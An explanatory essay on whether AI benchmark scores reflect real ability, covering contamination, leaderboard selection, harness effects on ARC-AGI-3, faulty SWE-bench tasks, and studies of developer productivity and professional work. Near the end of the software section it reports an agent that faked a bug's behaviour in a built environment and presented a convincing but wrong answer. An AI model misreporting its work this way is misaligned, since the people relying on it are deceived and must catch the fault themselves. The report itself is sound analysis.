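| Someone built the harness for this test | Use the harness on tasks its builders have not seen |

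The experiments with equal practice also tested the effect of question format. The newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the questions had no listed answer options.

### A twin of a school mathematics test

The best-known check for contamination is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Human writers, working without help from a language model, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks.

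A lower score on a new test is evidence of contamination only if the new test is no harder than the original. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data dates from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

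Some later models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the twin. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on it, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, chance can move a score of 80% by about two points in either direction, so a consistent drop across a family of models is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

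Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it on data derived from GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K problems.

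The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone, so the team thinks strong models learn to solve such problems even when they have seen the test.

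### Choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, gets new requests every day. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. Models can't have memorised requests that haven't been written yet, but developers can still choose which model to list.

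In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data from 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

Private testing can raise a rating even if every version is identical, because each rating depends partly on luck in which visitors voted and what they asked. If luck typically moves a rating by 11 points, the higher of two identical versions' ratings will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 17, and the highest of 27 about 22.

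To test this on the site, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. Arena's stronger argument is that the effect is small. It calculates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

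Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a much larger gain, although their paper reports it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. If versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found the one that visitors prefer.

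Visitors' preferences may still reflect only a narrow range of abilities. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment didn't measure human votes, but it does show that training can greatly improve results on one style of request without similar gains elsewhere.

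Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that its rules let any developer test several versions of a model. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows this. The site now marks a privately tested model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. These new votes are the right check for whether a high rating was luck, but they can't detect tuning to visitors' tastes, because they come from the same kind of visitor.

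### Games without instructions

GSM1k contains new examples of a familiar task, while ARC-AGI-3 makes the task itself unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games.

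Only 25 games are public. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps another 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. It made these private games harder and gave them mostly different rules because it believes leading models had been trained on material from its earlier puzzles. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and when the foundation tested Gemini 3 on them, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. A developer could also have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the correct solutions, after which hidden puzzles of the same type would hardly be new to the trained model.

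The score depends on how many moves a model needs. If people need 10 moves to finish a level and a model needs 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%, of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that finishes the first two as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 20%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%, so the benchmark score is not the share of games a model can finish.

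The human standard also needs careful interpretation. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games used to test commercial models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness.

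### The model or the whole system

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
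| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move, but hardly at all when the harness kept it. Surprisingly, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

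OpenAI had already blamed the harness for the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history, while it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also show a large effect.

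Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made this mistake, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, both with the Standard harness. Changing the model accounts for that 55-point rise, and changing the harness accounts for Astra's further 37-point rise. Neither source gives Sol's score on the private games with the Provider Adapter, so we can't tell how much better Astra is when both models keep their reasoning.

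Whether the extra points reflect the model's own ability depends on what the harness adds. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, so its customers benefit from them on other long tasks too. A harness with hand-written strategies adds its builders' knowledge of the games, and the points gained that way are weak evidence of how the system would do on other tasks.

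The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game in this example was among the three it names as targets, so the harness seems to have helped with some new games and not with others.

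A common harness is the obvious choice for comparing developers, but it isn't perfectly neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning may handicap them more than a competitor's models. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The score of the whole system matters more to a company choosing a product, as long as the test uses the harness the company will get.

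Neither score accounts for thinking time or money. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. But the run with the Standard harness at the same effort cost about $26,000, or nearly $500 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### A test of something unusual

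To tell the deep explanation from the contingent one, Epoch AI proposed testing models on an unusual task, using an uncontaminated benchmark. A researcher would check whether models with higher general scores also do better on it, ideally comparing models of similar age and size.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come fairly close to carrying out this test. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use with people:

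- In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing item in a three-by-three pattern.
- In a search game, it looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out.
- In a card-sorting game, it works out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning.

The team tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best matched or beat small groups of people on the text versions, but most models did worse with images. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one image version of the search game and 0.99 when the team added a text description of the same boxes, so its main problem was reading the picture.

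Ten models' average scores on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. All ten came out in 2025, so release date is less likely to explain the correlation than in most such comparisons, but the models still differ in size and budget. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the link is probably strong, but its exact strength is unclear.

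The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the general average. With ten models, the interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, which is too wide to show whether the matrices measure a separate ability. The top of that range equals the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. The team that ran the matrices also turned off reasoning for two of the models because they used up their output limit before answering, and that alone could have weakened the correlation.

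Answer format also affected which model appeared to reason better. When the text matrices came with eight answer options, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56.0% and GPT-5 solved 54.0%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

NeuroCognition therefore only partly meets Epoch AI's conditions. The text matrices are new, but the image matrices come from an existing dataset. The tests are decades old, and models have probably been trained on many descriptions of them. ARC-AGI-3's games are more unusual, but its designers looked for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. This resembles the selection problem Epoch AI warned about, because tests that leading models fail attract more attention.

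### Whether the test measures what it claims to

New questions are of little use if they test the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, to see how well each supported its claim to measure a particular ability. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Among those that defined the ability, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers would dispute.

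Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. For the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a special output format, so a model could fail because of formatting even if its answer was otherwise correct. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

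Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on new contest problems would therefore not predict how it handles large, awkward numbers, even though both tasks count as mathematics.

A valid, unseen test also stops being useful once the best models all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, classed nearly half of 60 text benchmarks as saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best score, Δ, by the noise they expect in that gap, SE, and calculate

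saturation = exp(−(Δ/SE)²).

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. But the team calculates the noise using the square root of the number of questions in a benchmark, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93% on 1,000 questions, the formula uses 32 questions and gives 0.76, which the team calls high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions would give almost zero.

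When the team made that change across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), but the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated is therefore more reliable than the claim that half of all the benchmarks are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation. This is weak evidence because only four of their benchmarks were private, but it makes sense, since models can improve enough to saturate a test even when privacy stops them from memorising the answers. Astra, for example, scored its 99.9% on games that the foundation had kept private.

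### What a pass and a fail establish

Suppose a model scores 90% on a public benchmark and 90% on new questions that are equally hard. Memorised answers can't explain the second score, so the model can do this kind of task. The result doesn't show that it can do other kinds, or that its ability came from general improvement, because training it on a million similar questions would produce the same scores.

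OpenAI released Astra about six months after the foundation had made the format and 25 of the games public, so OpenAI had time to train it on similar games. Outsiders don't know whether it did. Astra's score of 62.7% is good evidence that it can learn hidden games of this sort, but much weaker evidence that the same improvement extends to unrelated work.

If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on equally hard new ones, the public score overstated its ability by about 10 points. The cause could be memorised answers, training on similar data or choosing the version that happened to score best on the public questions, and the two scores alone can't distinguish between them. The model still solved four in five of the new questions, so the drop doesn't mean that it can't do the task.

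Very low scores need extra checks because they can come from a faulty answer key, a strict output format, or a harness that hinders the model. By July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one public ARC-AGI-3 game. But GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

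## Software engineering measured in four ways

A model that passes an unseen test has shown that it can do one kind of task. Software engineering is a good field for studying how useful that ability is outside the test, because programmers' tools record nearly every step of their work.

Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores projects and records every change to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A developer then changes the code, saves the work in small steps called commits, and submits the result as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the request and ask for changes or merge it into the main version, which they periodically package as a release. Researchers have measured whether AI-written code passes tests, whether maintainers would accept it, how much developers get done with AI, and how much finished software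 reaches users.

### Passing the tests

Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, comes from an issue that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. To succeed, the changed code must pass all of the task's tests, which the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the issue is fixed. The others pass on the old code and check whether the change broke something else.

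Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it published in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Leading models solved 40% to 52% of these in early 2025. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't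 include. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so 80.9% could already be close to the highest score a model can reach through skill alone.

Models can pass some faulty tests if they remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

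OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

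OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the scores of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

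A broken task doesn't always lower the score. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers gave that as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 36 with a different main fault, such as a missing requirement. It may have guessed the requirement from nearby code or remembered the original fix.

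The broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, however. If models had failed all 249 at first and passed them all later, that would account for 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points must have come from sound tasks. OpenAI found some signs of memorised solutions on SWE-bench Pro too, but fewer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Models therefore did get better at resolving issues, but it is uncertain by how much.

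### Getting past a maintainer

Tests check what a program does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. To see how much these qualities matter, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

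The AI code came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which each attempted 95 issues. About 56% of the attempts passed the automated tests. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where maintainers would have accepted a fix that failed the tests, so it counted all failed attempts as rejections. On this basis, the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts.

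Maintainers also reject some code that their own projects once accepted. METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed.

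This adjustment overstates the share of good fixes if reviewers also accept some bad ones. For example, if reviewers accept 68% of good fixes and 10% of bad ones, and they accept 34% of a model's fixes overall, METR's method would put the share of good fixes at 34/68, or 50%. The true share would be 41%.

Reviewers gave three main reasons for rejection: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or its quality was poor. The mix of reasons changed between models, which a single pass rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where code that passed didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many test failures were replaced by working but badly written code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Claude models.

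Acceptance also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference shrank to 4 points, well within the noise, when METR included only the models that had led the field at release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

The conditions differed from those of ordinary work. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and thinks better instructions might close much of it. All five models are at least a year old, and nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

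Acceptance of code on live projects would be a poor substitute for this kind of blind review, because maintainers may not look closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

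### Trials with working developers

Developers don't have to accept an AI's first attempt, so AI's effect on their work could be larger or smaller than the test scores or the reviews suggest. METR measured this effect in a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

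The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

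Both newer estimates suggest AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide nearly the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no effect.

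The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR believes AI probably saved more time than it estimated, but can't say how much more. It is considering short, intensive trials and trials in which each developer works entirely with or entirely without AI.

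### A company that tried to double its output

Studies of company records don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

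Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, about 12% of which came immediately, while the rest grew with use.

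The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across the team's methods, the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the two strictest methods gave results that chance could explain. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target based on counting pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers added new features and bug fixes at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

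Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This difference may help reconcile the company's results with METR's first trial, in which developers mostly worked on mature projects. The two studies also measure different things, output and time per task. A developer who needs 18% less time per task can do about 22% more tasks in the same hours, which is still well short of 46%.

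Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed roughly flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though this measure would miss code that works for now but is hard to maintain.

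Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. A company that counts only merged pull requests would miss both the higher spending and the thinner review. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because conditions were so favourable.

### From code to finished products

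An increase in pull requests is only an intermediate result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier, before the newer tools spread, and compared how each one's output changed over the following 30 weeks.

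The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a task and return a finished pull request.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
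| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The headline figures are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. The 180% is the sum of the effects for autocomplete users in 2022 (36%) and for users of interactive and autonomous agents in 2025 (109% and 34%), so no single group of developers showed an increase that large. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents because the researchers couldn't isolate those agents' contribution. It also covers far fewer people, because it includes only developers who had made a release before adopting the tool.

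That last difference might cause some of the decline. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active developers but by only 62% among the most active, and people who publish releases are probably more active than average. But this doesn't explain all of the decline, because Demirer and colleagues report that gains shrank towards the later stages at every level of activity.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check, the team applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Even if that entire rise came from busy periods, an effect of that size would explain only about a fifth of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

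Better models seem to explain part of the gain. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect on commits was fairly steady for months, then jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. At their own company, He and colleagues could not find an effect from new model releases. A false release date seemed to have as much effect in their analysis as the real ones, because everyone's AI use was rising at the time.

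*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result, based on a program trained to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish, but that this has raised their output by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code may have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much more work gets done.

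App store data show whether people use the additional software. Before agents became common, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 were. New releases also recovered or grew on Google's Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any store that Demirer and colleagues could measure.

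The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't meeting previously unmet needs. But if the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach it still rises by a third. Some of the extra apps may therefore have found small audiences, even though total use stayed flat.

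Flat use doesn't prove that the apps are bad, either. People have limited time for apps and find most of them through rankings and recommendations, so good new ones could go unnoticed. App store data also doesn't cover the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

### Why the gain shrinks

Writing code is only one stage of making software. Someone must first decide what the program should do, and later others review the code, fit it into the existing system and maintain it. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, four of which go to writing code. If AI makes that stage four times faster and the other stages take as long as before, the feature takes seven hours.

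| Stage | Without AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, slower review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing code | 4 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Review | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Integration and maintenance | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.43 times | 1.25 times |

In general, if a stage takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

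1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. With f = 0.4 and s = 4, that is 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.4. Even if writing code took no time at all, the other six hours would remain, and the whole process would be only 1.67 times faster.

The last column adds an hour of review because someone has to understand code they didn't write. If prompting, waiting and correcting the AI's work added more than three hours in total, the feature would take longer than before, even though the model writes code four times as fast. A developer can therefore lose time with a model that scores well on SWE-bench.

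The calculation assumes that one person does every stage and can spend the saved hours on the next feature. When different people do the work, the slowest stage limits how many changes get finished. If programmers go from 100 to 200 pull requests a week but reviewers can handle only 100, the number of finished changes doesn't rise, and a queue for review builds up. The company in He and colleagues' study avoided this partly by letting more changes through without human review.

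Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula for how a gain passes from one stage to the next. If the output of one stage rises by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output rises by

G = (θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ).

The weight θ measures how much the next stage depends on output from the one before, and ρ depends on how well the two inputs can replace each other. With ρ = −1, this is the same formula as the time calculation, with θ in place of f. The best fit to the autocomplete results was θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Applying the formula five times, starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, gives these predictions:

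| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. The good fit gives the model limited support, since the team chose two numbers to match five. Some of the early drop could also have a simpler cause, such as code that takes more lines to do the same thing. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised.

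The formula fits agents less well. Interactive agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by far more than the autocomplete pattern predicts from their effect on lines of code. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents help directly with those later stages. If future systems also take over review and release, the gap between code written and software shipped could narrow even if AI gets no better at writing code.

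Some teams might replace much of their code review with testing. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recalls working at a hardware company that did no code review by default and had about 1,000 machines generating and running tests around the clock. He argues that AI makes this approach practical for more teams, and says that others who tried it quickly found bugs. But checking an agent's work can still require a person. When Luu asked an agent to find the change that had introduced a bug, it picked the wrong one and made a convincing video of the bug, using an environment it had built to fake the behavior. He found this out only when he tried to reproduce the bug himself. The agent's next answer was correct, and he thinks the agent still saved him a lot of time.

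## Professional work and everyday use

Few professions record their work as thoroughly as software engineering does. To measure progress elsewhere, researchers usually collect assignments that professionals have already completed, give the same assignments to AI systems and have people compare the results. They then measure progress separately for each occupation or kind of project. One assignment may require writing, arithmetic, visual taste and knowledge of the trade, so these tests don't show which ability improved.

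### GDPval and the judgement of experts

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

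Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and used these for its main comparisons. Half of them take a professional five hours or less.

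Another expert from the same occupation then ranks the AI's work and the professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source, because Grok occasionally named itself and Claude often wrote in the first person. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a single comparison is noisy, but each model's score averages nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks.

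In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the professional's or better. It was especially strong on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly.

The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some occupations every model did badly. Models also did worse on longer tasks. When the team cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

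When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They called about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that they called catastrophic.

More recent scores come from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, which uses a different scale, Elo ratings. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5, so graders should prefer its work to Fable 5's at least 64% of the time. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the two models scored 61 and 60. An Elo rating can't be converted into a success rate against professionals unless the professionals are rated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra leads in professional work, but that is the developer's own assessment.

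### How a better score turns into saved time

A professional who uses AI has to check its work and redo whatever isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time per task as

M + R + (1 − w) · H.

M is the model's working time, R is the time a person needs to review the result, w is the share of results that are good enough, and H is the time the professional would need without AI. On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. The first two rows below use the team's figures, and the other two combine GPT-5's speed with hypothetical higher success rates.

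| Share good enough | Expected time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 70% | 235 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but the whole job got only 12% faster. With GPT-4o, the professional would have lost time. The professional breaks even when the model's success rate is about 28%, because the time saved then equals the time spent reviewing. Even a perfect model would make the job only 3.6 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

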